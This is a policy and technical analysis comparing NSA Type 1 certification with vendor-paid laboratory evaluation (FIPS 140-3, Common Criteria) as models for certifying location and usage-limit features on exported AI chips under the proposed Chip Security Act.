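# Government evaluation and commercial laboratory evaluation of high-assurance hardware, as models for certifying AI chip governance features

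## What has to be certified, and against whom

High-assurance hardware is equipment whose security is critical, such as the encryptors that carry military traffic or the modules in which banks keep their keys. Buyers seldom rely on the maker's claims about such equipment, and there are two ways to check them. A government can examine the device with its own experts, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) does before granting its Type 1 designation to equipment that encrypts classified information. Or the vendor can hire a private laboratory to test the product under a published scheme such as FIPS 140-3 (for cryptographic modules) or Common Criteria (for IT products in general), and a public authority then decides whether to certify it.

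AI chips may soon need one of these arrangements or a mixture of them. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful processors for training and running AI models, but smugglers evade the restrictions, and Congress is close to requiring that exported chips include a way to detect diversion. Anyone relying on that feature needs reason to believe it works even when the people holding the chip want it to fail.

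### Three governance features

A governance feature is a function of an AI chip that reports or limits where or how the chip's holder uses it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys several of these features, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers.

Location verification is the closest to wide use. In its ping-based form, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to it and sends the result back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds puts the chip within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal travels through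 optical fibre. The holder can add delay to make the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot remove delay. The weak point is the key. Someone who copies it out of the chip can load it into an ordinary computer beside the landmark, which will then pass the test on behalf of a chip on another continent.

A usage licence goes further and limits what the chip does. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that operate only while they hold a valid cryptographic licence. In a simple version, the regulator signs a message that names the chip and allows it a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature, counts down the work, and stops at zero unless a new licence arrives. An attacker can bypass this limit in several ways. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the right instant can make a processor skip the signature check. Resetting the counter restores an old allowance. Replacing the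 regulator's public key in the chip's memory with the attacker's own lets the attacker issue licences.

Signed reports of use leave the chip running and show an outsider what it did, such as how much computation went into a training run. O'Gara and colleagues find them attractive because a developer could prove such facts to a regulator without handing over the model or its data. An attacker can falsify a report by stealing the signing key or by altering the measurement before the chip signs it.

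Governance features do not necessarily require new silicon. The same researchers point out that firmware or driver updates may be enough where a chip already has secure boot (it starts only with code that its maker has signed) or a trusted execution environment (a region of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine). Updates make deployment faster, but the governance feature is then only as secure as the chip's existing protections, which the maker may have designed for an owner less likely to attack them.

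### Why a certificate

A regulator cannot tell from ordinary operation whether a governance feature is sound, because the records will still look normal if the feature fails. For example, a stolen key produces the same signatures as a key still in its chip.

With one vendor, a regulator might manage this by learning that vendor's design. Something similar is already happening with Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States (newer cloud providers, which rent out AI chips) to install its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia describes a software agent on the host server that streams measurements to a cloud service, and a cryptographic check of the chip's integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas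 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the tool estimates location partly from communication delay. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement. Nvidia designed and operates the tool, and the agent runs on the customer's server, so anyone who relies on the result relies on Nvidia's judgement that a customer cannot falsify it.

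This stops being workable once several vendors must meet one requirement. AMD sells AI chips too, and the legislation before Congress covers any data-centre chip in certain export-control classes, whoever designed it. Each vendor would present a different mechanism and its own account of why the mechanism is secure. Protection against tampering costs money and sometimes reduces performance, so a vendor that builds the weakest mechanism the rule allows has an advantage over its competitors. A certificate lets the regulator compare vendors on common terms, because it records which version of a product was tested, which requirements it met, and how severe the testing was.

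### The attacker who holds the chip

How severe the evaluation must be depends on the attacker. The hard case for governance features is a state that has bought or diverted many chips, has laboratories and years to work on them, and gains from defeating the feature. O'Gara and colleagues call for protection against both physical and non-intrusive attacks by well-resourced actors, "potentially up to and including state-level actors".

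A state could acquire that many chips through smuggling, lawful purchase or both. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip concerned, but the figure gives some idea of how many chips a change of policy could put in one country.

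Designers of security hardware more often have two other attackers in mind, a thief and a remote hacker. A thief has one or a few devices and little time, because the owner notices the loss, reports it and has the keys cancelled. A remote hacker may have plenty of time but never touches the device, and has to work through the interfaces the owner exposes to the network while the owner installs patches and watches the logs. In both cases, the rightful holder wants the device's security to work. We will call this the custody assumption.

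When the holder of a chip is hostile, certification cannot assume that the holder will help protect its governance feature. The holder will not report a broken seal, or install a security patch unless the chip stops working without it. The holder also controls the power supply, the clock, the temperature and the host computer. Because chips of one model share a design, the holder can destroy fifty of them while learning how to open another.

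The number of chips an attacker holds also matters, because the cost of finding an attack is spread across all of them. If finding an attack costs F and repeating it on each further chip costs v, an attacker with N chips pays F/N + v per chip. For illustration, a $50 million laboratory programme spread over 100,000 chips comes to $500 a chip. That is little for hardware this valuable, so whether the attack is affordable depends mainly on v. If the programme produces software that anyone can install, v is close to zero and the feature no longer protects the chips. If each chip needs $20,000 of delicate bench work, unlocking the same stock costs a further $2 billion, and the feature is still useful even though an attack exists. A regulator therefore needs an evaluation that estimates the cost of repeating an attack as well as reporting whether one exists.

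The smuggling uncovered so far is much cruder than the attacks this standard guards against, which is an argument for a lower standard. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, recounts allegations that defendants in one case staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. A modest feature would catch people like that, and there is a fair case for deploying modest features now. But smugglers swap labels because inspectors check labels. Once inspectors rely on signatures from the chip instead, smugglers will have reason to attack the chip, and a state that wants the computing power will have strong reason to fund such an attack.

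### Terms, roles and measures

Evaluation means examining and testing a product's security against stated requirements. Certification is an authority's formal decision that the product passed. One body may do both, or two bodies may split the work. Where private laboratories do the testing, the scheme must first approve the laboratories. This approval, called accreditation, attests to a laboratory's competence and procedures, not to the security of any product.

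Assurance is justified confidence that a product's security claims hold, which is different from the strength of those claims. A location feature that signs with a well-chosen modern algorithm supports the strong claim that no one will forge a signature by calculation, but the choice of algorithm provides no assurance that the key never leaves the chip.

That confidence can come from conformance testing and, to a much greater degree, from adversarial testing. Conformance testing checks that a product does what a standard specifies. For location verification, a tester might confirm that the chip uses an approved signature algorithm and rejects malformed requests. In adversarial testing, skilled evaluators try to defeat the product by any route within a set budget. They might measure the same chip's power consumption while it signs, hoping to infer the key, or fire a laser at the circuit that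 guards the key. A product can pass every conformance test and still be defeated in the first week of adversarial testing. However, a failed attack shows only that those evaluators could not defeat the product in the time they had.

Any scheme also needs someone to pay for the evaluation, someone to test, someone to decide, and someone to rely on the result. In the vendor-paid schemes, these are typically the vendor, an accredited laboratory, a government office and the buyer. For Type 1 equipment, the NSA both tests and decides, and it is part of the government that relies on the result. Exported AI chips fit neither pattern neatly, because the US government relies on the certificate, while the buyer may be the attacker and would then prefer a weak product.

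Five measures allow a comparison of the two models:

- depth: how far the evaluators go in attacking the product, and with how much knowledge of its design
- skill: whether they can do what the expected attacker can do
- independence: how free they are of anyone who gains from a particular verdict
- throughput: how many products the scheme can handle in a year, and how long each one waits
- cost: what an evaluation takes in money and engineering time, whoever pays

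Evaluating a modern chip in depth takes time, and few people have the skill to attack one, so a scheme that requires both depth and skilled attackers will probably handle few products.

### The Chip Security Act

The bill that would create the demand for all this is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to the official action line in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill. (Bloomberg Government's same-day report mentions a voice vote; the recorded tally is the better evidence.)

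Its supporters then turned to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. By November the Senate's version included the Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, had agreed to include it in the final package. Her sources said the text had changed little. The package was still unpublished, and neither chamber had voted on it. The Act has good prospects but is not yet law.

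The details below come from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill on 28 June. Lawmakers circulated revised language in November, so the final wording may differ. The Secretary of Commerce would have charge of the whole process, on this timetable:

| Step | Deadline | If enacted in late December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
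| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule; exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of enhanced mechanisms, then yearly for three years | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Power to require enhanced mechanisms | up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

These are maximum periods, and Commerce could move faster. They are longer than those in the original text of May 2025, which allowed 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the assessment. The original also required the Secretary to impose enhanced mechanisms, whereas the committee's text only permits it. Both comparisons come from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise.

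The basic requirement is looser than the bill's name suggests. A "chip security mechanism" can be ping-based location verification, a periodic on-site audit, or a periodic attestation by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could therefore meet the first deadline without any governance feature in the chip. The bill also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. Of the three features described above, the bill plainly envisages only location verification, done through software or firmware. A usage licence that stops the chip looks very like a kill switch, which its drafters took care not to require.

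The assessment of enhanced mechanisms is worded much more like a security evaluation. Commerce would have to examine methods of preventing tampering, analyse how susceptible those methods are to manipulation, and estimate what it would cost an adversary to circumvent them at scale (F/N + v). It would also have to assess whether a mechanism might introduce new vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* emphasises this last risk. American and allied customers use the same chips, so an outsider who found a flaw in the mechanism might read their locations or even disable their hardware. Evaluators would therefore have to consider both a holder trying to disable the feature and an outsider trying to use it against an honest holder.

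The bill does not name the evaluators. It requires Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense (which includes the NSA) and Energy (which oversees the national laboratories). An earlier Senate bill gave Defense a larger role by requiring both Commerce and Defense to examine possible mechanisms, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted. The June text does not provide for accredited laboratories, a test standard or a certificate. Experts from universities and federally funded research centres may offer advice, but Commerce could complete every required assessment from documents and consultation, without anyone attacking a chip.

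## Taking a device through NSA Type 1 certification

The NSA does far more to approve an encryptor for classified traffic than the Chip Security Act would require of the Commerce Department. It chooses which products to examine, sets their design requirements, evaluates them with its own experts, and controls how users store and account for the finished units.

A network encryptor is a good example because its purpose is simple. It sits between a classified network and an untrusted one, such as the internet. Engineers call the side that handles readable data red and the side that handles encrypted data black. The encryptor fails if readable data, or the key that protects it, reaches the black side.

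### What Type 1 means

The standard definition comes from CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets policy for US government systems that handle classified information. In the 2010 edition, CNSS defined a Type 1 product as cryptographic equipment that the NSA has classified or certified for encrypting and decrypting classified and sensitive national security information "when appropriately keyed". Developers must have followed established NSA business processes and used algorithms that the NSA approves. The same edition had three lower types, which involved the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US body for Common Criteria evaluations:

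| Type | Who stands behind the product | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NSA | Classified and sensitive national security information |
| 2 | NSA | Unclassified national security information |
| 3 | NIST (approved cryptography) or NIAP (evaluation) | Sensitive unclassified government information, or commercial information |
| 4 | The vendor alone | Nothing for which NSA or NIST certifies it |

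The 2010 edition of the CNSS glossary marked all four types as candidates for deletion, and the April 2015 edition has no entry for any of them. The category survived under the name "NSA-approved product", though vendors still say "Type 1". The 2015 definition, reproduced on NIST's page *NSA-approved product*, is worded almost the same as the old Type 1 definition, including the conditions on keys, algorithms and business processes.

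The condition about business processes matters most here, because how a product came about is part of what the NSA certifies. A vendor cannot design and finish an encryptor on its own and then ask for a Type 1 test.

### Admission

Companies usually seek Type 1 certification through the Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program, or CCEP (COMSEC is short for communications security). The NSA provides standards, algorithms, evaluations and guidance, while industry designs, develops and produces the equipment, according to NIST's glossary entry *commercial COMSEC evaluation program (CCEP)*.

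NSA (2009) described the route in ten steps, eight of which come before the security evaluation. The vendor contacts the agency's business office, receives a questionnaire about the product, and returns it. If the NSA finds a business case, the vendor writes a detailed proposal, and the NSA reviews the technology and market. Once the agency accepts the product, the two sides sign a legal agreement. The security evaluation is the ninth step and certification is the tenth.

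The NSA is this selective about which products it evaluates because it has few evaluators. It weighs each proposal against national needs and uses what it has called its "limited" resources on products that will provide the government with secure communications widely and inexpensively. It can therefore reject a well-designed encryptor because the government already has a similar one.

Older rules also restricted who could apply. Under the Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988), a CCEP vendor had to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence, hold a security clearance for its facility, and satisfy an NSA survey of its product assurance. (The E in CCEP then stood for "Endorsement".)

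Developers have had other routes to certification. The 2010 glossary describes the User Partnership Program, under which a government agency worked with the NSA to develop equipment for that agency's own application. NSA's *Certified Product Sales and Support* describes a programme meant to make more products available with relatively little demand on NSA staff. However, Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series*, a white paper from a maker of military storage equipment, says that a new Type 1 device normally needs the backing of a significant defence programme, both to fund it and to obtain the NSA's support.

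This filter suits a customer that wants a few good encryptors, but it would work badly for an export rule. If the law required every exported AI chip to have a certified governance feature, an evaluator that declined a vendor for lack of national need would in effect bar that vendor from exporting AI chips. The agency would need either a duty to evaluate every vendor or a fair rule for ordering the queue.

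### Requirements and design reviews

Almost all the engineering work falls within the ninth step, about which the NSA has published very little. According to Curtiss-Wright, the agency examines cryptographic security, functional security, tamper resistance, unwanted emissions, and the security of manufacture and distribution, but the requirements themselves are classified. Government documents independently confirm several of these areas, so an outsider can work out what the evaluation covers, though not the exact schedule or the criteria for passing.

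Certification begins with the requirements a device must meet. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 8523.01 Communications Security* (2021) makes the NSA's director responsible for setting standards for COMSEC products, evaluating the products, and approving deviations. It also requires cryptographic products that defence organisations sponsor or endorse, including those from the CCEP, to meet NSA/CSS Policy 3-9, *Cryptographic Modernization*, of April 2018.

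A network encryptor must also meet a specification that lets units from different makers communicate. Under CNSS (2007), every internet protocol encryptor that agencies acquired after 30 September 2008 to protect national security systems or information had to meet the core requirements of High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor (HAIPE) version 3. Other requirements depend on how the customer will use the device. According to Curtiss-Wright, the NSA applies different factors to Secret and Top Secret data, and to equipment that operates with or without people nearby.

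The vendor proposes a design to meet the requirements, and the agency can criticise it before the vendor commits to hardware. The Department of Defense's instruction assigns the NSA's side of this work to a Cybersecurity Certification Manager. Before certification, the vendor and this manager must both complete technical reports that meet the NSA's requirements. In a laboratory scheme, by contrast, the certifying office mainly reads what the vendor and its hired laboratory have written.

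Any reviewer of a network encryptor would ask what crosses from red to black without encryption. Routers on the untrusted network need addresses, so some information about each packet must bypass the cipher. A faulty or malicious program on the red side could hide a message in that information, for instance by varying the order or size of packets. The designer can limit how much leaks this way by fixing packet sizes and rewriting header fields, with some loss of speed. Such a change is cheap at the design stage but very expensive after the vendor has made the circuit boards, so there is good reason to involve evaluators early.

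### Cryptography and single faults

The vendor implements a cipher that the NSA has approved. The 2010 glossary divides approved algorithms into Suite A, which is classified, and Suite B, which is public. Part of the verification can be a routine test that feeds the device known inputs and keys and compares its outputs with the correct ones.

A device can pass that test and still be insecure. Suppose the encryptor generates a stream of secret bits k from its key and a counter, and combines it with the message p by exclusive-or, so that the encrypted message is c = p ⊕ k. If a power cut resets the counter, the device will use the same k for a second message p′. An eavesdropper who recorded both can compute

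c ⊕ c′ = (p ⊕ k) ⊕ (p′ ⊕ k) = p ⊕ p′

If an encryptor loses its counter when the power fails, it can encrypt two messages with the same secret stream. Combining the two encrypted messages cancels the stream, and the patterns of ordinary language are often enough to separate them. The encryptor computes its algorithm correctly throughout, so an evaluator finds the flaw only by asking where the device stores the counter and what happens to it when the power fails.

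Security fault analysis extends that question to every component. CNSS defines it as an assessment, usually of hardware, that determines a device's security properties when a hardware fault occurs. The analyst supposes that a component has failed in a particular way and traces the consequences to the black side. For example, if an encryptor has a maintenance mode that bypasses the cipher, one control line stuck in the wrong state might send classified data out unencrypted.

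The usual remedy is to design the device so that data leaks only if two independent parts both fail. If each of two switches has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in 100 million. This holds only if the failures are independent, so the analyst has to look for a power supply or clock that the switches share. The device must also detect the first failure and stop transmitting, because if it continues with one broken switch, a failure of the other will expose the data. In ordinary engineering practice, the vendor would prepare this analysis and the evaluator would look for faults the vendor missed, but the NSA does not publish how complete the analysis must be.

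The same calculation is less reassuring for an AI chip held by an adversary. Someone who controls the supply voltage can try to disturb both switches at once, and the probability of accidental failure is then a poor guide to the probability that the attack succeeds. The public definition does not specify whether the NSA's analysis includes deliberate faults.

### Tamper protection and TEMPEST

Tamper protection guards against someone who opens the case. A common design surrounds the sensitive circuits with sensors and erases the keys when a sensor trips. CNSS calls this erasure zeroization and defines it as altering or deleting the stored contents so that nobody can recover them. The vendor has to provide the sensors, the circuit that erases the keys, and enough stored energy to run that circuit after an attacker cuts the power. A serious evaluator would try to defeat these protections, perhaps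 by drilling where there is no sensor or by cooling the memory so that it retains its contents. How far the NSA goes in such attacks is classified.

Erasing keys after tampering protects an encryptor's owner, because a thief gains little from an encryptor without its keys. It helps a regulator less, because a chip that erases its location key can no longer prove where it is but can still train models, unless the governance feature also stops it from computing. A Type 1 tamper design would therefore need a different response to intrusion before it could protect a usage limit.

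TEMPEST is the government's name for work on unwanted emissions from electronic circuits. A wire that carries readable data may emit faint radio signals or disturb the power line, and so reveal the data to a receiver outside. The vendor limits these emissions with shielding, filters and distance between red and black wiring. The evaluator then measures what remains against NSA limits.

How much of a device's emanations must be contained depends partly on how close an eavesdropper can get. The 2010 glossary defines a "zone of control" as the space around the equipment where TEMPEST exploitation is impractical, or where someone has legal authority to find and remove the eavesdropper's equipment. Guards and fences therefore replace some of the shielding that would otherwise be needed. A diverted AI chip has no such zone, because its holder can place a probe directly on the package. A TEMPEST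 result would give the regulator some evidence about radiated leakage, but measured from farther away than the holder's probe would be.

### Keys and manufacture

The Type 1 definition includes the phrase "when appropriately keyed," so the government stays involved after the design is finished. CNSS describes a central facility under NSA oversight that produces physical and electronic keys and distributes them to US accounts worldwide. Local accounts pass the keys to users, who load them into the encryptor with a portable device. The Department of Defense requires cryptographic products that protect classified information to use NSA-approved key management infrastructure.

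The vendor has to show that the encryptor can receive, store and erase keys within a system that someone else runs. Keeping key management separate from the vendor limits what a dishonest vendor can do, because even complete design drawings do not include the keys in use. This separation is not universal, since Curtiss-Wright mentions one Type 1 disk encryptor that generates its own keys and another that takes them from the NSA.

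For location verification, the vendor could create the chip's signing key in the factory, or a public authority could supply it. The second option is closer to the NSA's practice, but it would bring a government key facility into the production of commercial chips, and foreign customers would probably object.

Manufacturing needs its own controls because evaluators examine only samples, while users depend on every unit. The Department of Defense's 1988 manual has a section on handling sensitive equipment during development and assembly. It covers access to the production area, breakage and scrap, lost material, subcontractors, and the reconciliation of production records. An adversary could learn about the design from a discarded board, or add a component to a board that goes missing and is later returned.

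The people need checking as well. CNSS Policy 3 covers everyone whose duties require continuing access to classified cryptographic information. Departments may require them to acknowledge that they could face a counterintelligence polygraph, and may restrict their unofficial foreign travel or contacts with foreign nationals. These measures are expensive and narrow the pool of possible employees, but they address insider risks that attacking a sample device cannot reveal.

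### Certification and control of the finished device

The NSA certifies a device by issuing a letter with conditions. For one category of equipment, CNSS requires users to follow both the letter, which the NSA's Information Assurance Director signs, and the product's operational security doctrine. The doctrine governs how users operate and protect the product. An encryptor certified for use in a guarded building is not automatically certified for use in an unattended vehicle. The Defense Information Systems Agency arranges separate interoperability testing for systems that need it.

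Many certified devices then become controlled cryptographic items (CCI). Such an item is unclassified while it holds no key, but the government still accounts for each unit. The rules in the 1988 manual show how this works:

- A named custodian takes responsibility for receiving, transferring, safeguarding and destroying the material on an organisation's account.
- A central office of record, outside the organisation that holds the devices, compares its own records with the custodian's inventory twice a year.
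- Auditors from that office visit, with or without warning.
- Anyone who moves the item commercially must use a carrier that provides constant surveillance.
- The holder reports any event that endangers the material, and the manual sets out procedures for emergency destruction.

CNSS also has lighter rules for "cryptographic high value products", which protect information up to Secret. Top Secret information normally needs classified or CCI equipment. Even the lighter rules bind users outside the government, because using the product counts as agreeing to them.

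Type 1 certification relies on the holder following custody rules as well as on the strength of the device. For AI chips, the accounting system would be easier to copy than the holders' compliance. A register of serial numbers and surprise inspections would help the Commerce Department detect missing chips, but inspectors cannot audit a data centre if its government refuses them entry.

Control continues until the device leaves service. The 2015 glossary defines a "time-compliance date", by which users must install a mandatory modification or lose approval to operate. The Department of Defense tells its components to budget for replacements before the NSA decertifies old products and algorithms. Curtiss-Wright describes Type 1 certification as virtually unlimited in time, with no need to repeat it unless someone finds a vulnerability. Both accounts can be true of a device for many years,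 but the Department's instruction is more authoritative, and it does not support treating the certificate as permanent.

### What outsiders cannot know

The NSA's leaked *Cryptographic Modernization (CryptoMod) Classification Guide* (2014) gives some idea of how much the agency keeps secret. The NSA wrote it in 2010, and *Der Spiegel* published it four years later. Under the guide, the fact that a certified product uses a named public algorithm from outside Suite B is classified as Secret for 25 years. The guide also allows staff to use the name of a public algorithm as cover for a classified one, so even a document that links an encryptor with a familiar cipher may not reveal which algorithm is inside. A list that matches equipment with its "critical year", a date in the agency's replacement planning, is Top Secret.

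The NSA keeps secret most of what a regulator would want to know before copying Type 1 certification. It does not publish the requirements, and outsiders cannot find out how many weeks its experts spend attacking a device, which attacks they attempt, how often products fail, or what flaws they have accepted. The NSA has good reason for this secrecy, since an adversary could use a list of attempted attacks to see which ones nobody tried. But it also means that outsiders cannot measure how thorough a typical Type 1 evaluation is.

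The NSA's staff are indirect evidence of its skill. In *Security Product Trust Demands Laboratory Test and Evaluation* (Robinson 2000), Michael Jacobs, then the agency's deputy director for information systems security, described an organisation of about 2,000 employees, most with more than 15 years' experience. He said the agency had "huge confidence" in equipment it built itself, after research down to the smallest detail, but that newer products and evaluation methods gave it less confidence. Jacobs was speaking about his own organisation, and not all 2,000 people were evaluators. His account makes skilled evaluation likely, but it doesn't show how the agency evaluated any particular encryptor.

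### Two evaluations in public view

Two evaluations with NSA involvement left a much better public record. Both products were designed for separation rather than encryption. Separation means running programs of different sensitivity on one processor while letting information pass between them only by permitted routes.

The AAMP7G, a microprocessor from the American avionics company Rockwell Collins, enforces separation in microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside the chip. Rockwell Collins engineers David Greve and Matthew Wilding, with Mark Vanfleet of the NSA, published the property they wanted in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (2003). The property concerns one step of the machine's operation and any one segment of memory, labeled *a*.

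Take two possible states of the machine, s and t, that satisfy three conditions:

1. The same partition (an isolated program with its own memory) is running in both.
2. Segment a has the same contents in both.
3. Every segment that the running partition can reach, and that the policy allows to influence a, has the same contents in both.

Then a must still have the same contents in both states after the next step. Everything else in s and t may differ. If a secret elsewhere in memory could affect a, some pair of states would violate the rule, so proving the rule for all pairs excludes every such leak in the model. Testing cannot do that, because there are far too many possible states to check.

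Rockwell Collins carried out the proof with ACL2, a program that checks each logical step. Wilding, Greve, Raymond Richards and David Hardin describe the proof in *Formal Verification of Partition Management for the AAMP7G Microprocessor* (2010). They proved that an abstract model of the partitioning system satisfied the policy, and that a detailed model of the microcode behaved like the abstract one. People then had to compare the detailed model with the actual microcode, because ACL2 can check only claims about the model. The engineers wrote that model to follow the microcode closely so that reviewers could compare the two line by line.

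In May 2005 the NSA certified the processor as able to handle unclassified and Top Secret information at the same time. The certificate came about two years after the policy was published, but the project began earlier, and the length of the NSA's own review is not public.

The second case, INTEGRITY-178B, is an operating system kernel (the core program that allots memory and processor time to other programs) from Green Hills Software. Its evaluation used the Common Criteria, which grade assurance from EAL1 to EAL7. Jacobs had told Robinson that the NSA itself evaluated products at EAL5 and above, because American commercial laboratories were qualified only for unclassified products. By the time of INTEGRITY-178B, the NSA was sharing the work. SAIC, a contractor with an accredited laboratory, conducted the evaluation, and NSA specialists tried to penetrate the kernel. NIAP issued the certificate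 in September 2008, at EAL6 with additional requirements.

Rockwell Collins supplied the formal analysis here too, which Richards describes in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* (2010). The team built an ACL2 model of the kernel's code and proved a more general version of the information-flow property used for the AAMP7G. People again had to check that the model matched the code. The final version of the protection profile, the set of requirements for this kind of kernel, dates from June 2007, about fifteen months before the certificate. The evaluation was already under way by then, so it took more than fifteen months.

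Evaluation this deep could be valuable for a governance feature such as a usage licence, which needs this kind of separation so that a customer's program cannot alter the counter that limits it. A proof would cover every program the customer could write, including ones that no tester had thought of. It would not cover an attack that uses a laser to change the counter directly, because neither ACL2 model includes the physics of the chip. Both proofs were feasible because the critical part was small, so a chip designer who wants one has to confine the governance feature to a small, isolated block rather than spread it through millions of lines of driver code.

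The NSA retired the kernel's protection profile in 2011, on the grounds that conformance alone did not give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel. An AI chip with a proven counter would have the same problem if the customer could still replace the regulator's key.

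## Taking a device through a vendor-paid laboratory

A vendor that wants a FIPS 140-3 or Common Criteria certificate hires a laboratory when it is ready, without having to persuade the NSA that the country needs its product. It can read most of the requirements in advance because standards bodies publish them, and it has a good deal of control over which parts of the product the laboratory examines.

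### FIPS 140-3: the boundary and the tests

FIPS 140-3 applies to cryptographic modules. It takes its security requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and its test methods from ISO/IEC 24759, according to Ezurio's vendor guide, *FIPS Cryptographic Modules*. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which issues the certificates.

The vendor first draws the module's boundary. The module is everything inside that line that performs cryptographic operations, and it may be much smaller than the product on sale. Thales TCT's *fips 140 certifications* gives the example of a server in which the validated module is a single card. Laboratories encourage vendors to keep the module small. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk for developers, Lawlor (2025) of the testing laboratory Lightship Security recommended the "smallest usable boundary"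 and warned that a larger scope earns "no brownie points". This is sound advice for a vendor, because every extra circuit or line of code inside the boundary must be documented and tested, and may have to be again when it changes.

The vendor also chooses a security level and prepares the documents. These include a public security policy, which describes the module and how to operate it, and a finite state model, which lists every state the module can be in and what causes it to move between them. Some testing laboratories also help with this preparation. For example, atsec offers readiness assessments and help producing both documents, according to its *Cryptographic Testing*.

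Lawlor counted 23 accredited laboratories worldwide in October 2025. Two narrower validations come before the main one, whichever laboratory the vendor hires. In the algorithm validation, the module processes a set of inputs, and NIST's server compares the outputs with the correct answers. In the random number generator validation, the laboratory analyses samples from the physical noise source to estimate how unpredictable the module's keys will be.

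The laboratory then works through the Derived Test Requirements, which break the standard into numbered assertions and list the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take for each one. For example, a module must be able to erase its keys. The vendor explains which command does this and where the keys are stored, and the tester runs the command and checks that the module can no longer use the keys. Testers also review source code. Lawlor estimated that testing alone takes two to four months for a typical Level 1 module, and told vendors to expect no credit for partial compliance.

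Because the steps are prescribed, two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same module. The list of steps can also grow as experts find new flaws. For example, NIST's guidance now requires vendors to address what happens when a power cut causes the loss of a counter used in one common encryption mode. But testers only have to complete the list, so a module can pass every test and still have a weakness that the requirements don't yet cover.

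### The four security levels

Physical protection rises steeply from Level 1 to Level 4:

| Level | Physical protection | Operator authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None required |
| 2 | Coatings, seals or locks that show signs of tampering | By role |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover | By individual identity |
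| 4 | Active protection against tampering from any direction, abnormal conditions and deliberate faults | By more than one factor |

The standard grades several areas separately, and the overall level cannot be higher than the lowest grade. NIST's (2026) list of modules under laboratory test on 28 November includes an Apple key store labelled "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

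The physical tests at Level 3 depend on how the vendor built the module. For a single chip, the tester tries to scrape or pry off the coating, and the module passes if the attempt would probably ruin the chip. For a box with a removable cover, the tester opens the cover and checks that the module erased its unprotected secrets. A chip outside its normal voltage or temperature range can also make errors that expose a key. The vendor may add circuits that shut the module down in such conditions, or the laboratory may push the module past its limits and confirm that it fails safely.

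At Level 4 the vendor no longer has that choice and must build in the protective circuits. A module made of several chips needs an envelope that detects intrusion, typically a mesh of very fine conductors wrapped around the board. If an attacker drills, grinds or dissolves the mesh, a conductor breaks and the module erases its secrets. A single-chip module needs a coating that resists solvents as well as prying. The vendor must also protect the module against deliberate faults, such as a voltage disturbance that makes a processor skip a licence check.

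These protections would be hard to apply to a whole AI accelerator. Such a chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat through the top of its package, and a hard coating or a wrapped mesh would interfere with cooling. A vendor could more easily put the governance feature's keys in a small security chip and seek Level 3 or 4 for that chip alone.

Even at Level 4, FIPS testing is mostly conformance testing. The tester attacks the coating or the mesh to confirm that a required protection works, but no team gets several months to find a way around it. The standard also covers non-invasive attacks, such as inferring a key from the module's power consumption, but for years NIST approved no measurements that a laboratory could use to pass or fail a module on them.

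### CMVP review: the Nitro card

When the tests are complete, the laboratory sends the CMVP its documents and a signed recommendation. NIST's *Modules In Process List* describes the next steps. The CMVP collects its fee and makes a quick first check, and the laboratory corrects any problems. The submission then waits for reviewers, who read it and return a single set of comments. The laboratory answers them, with more testing if necessary. After a final check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes the result.

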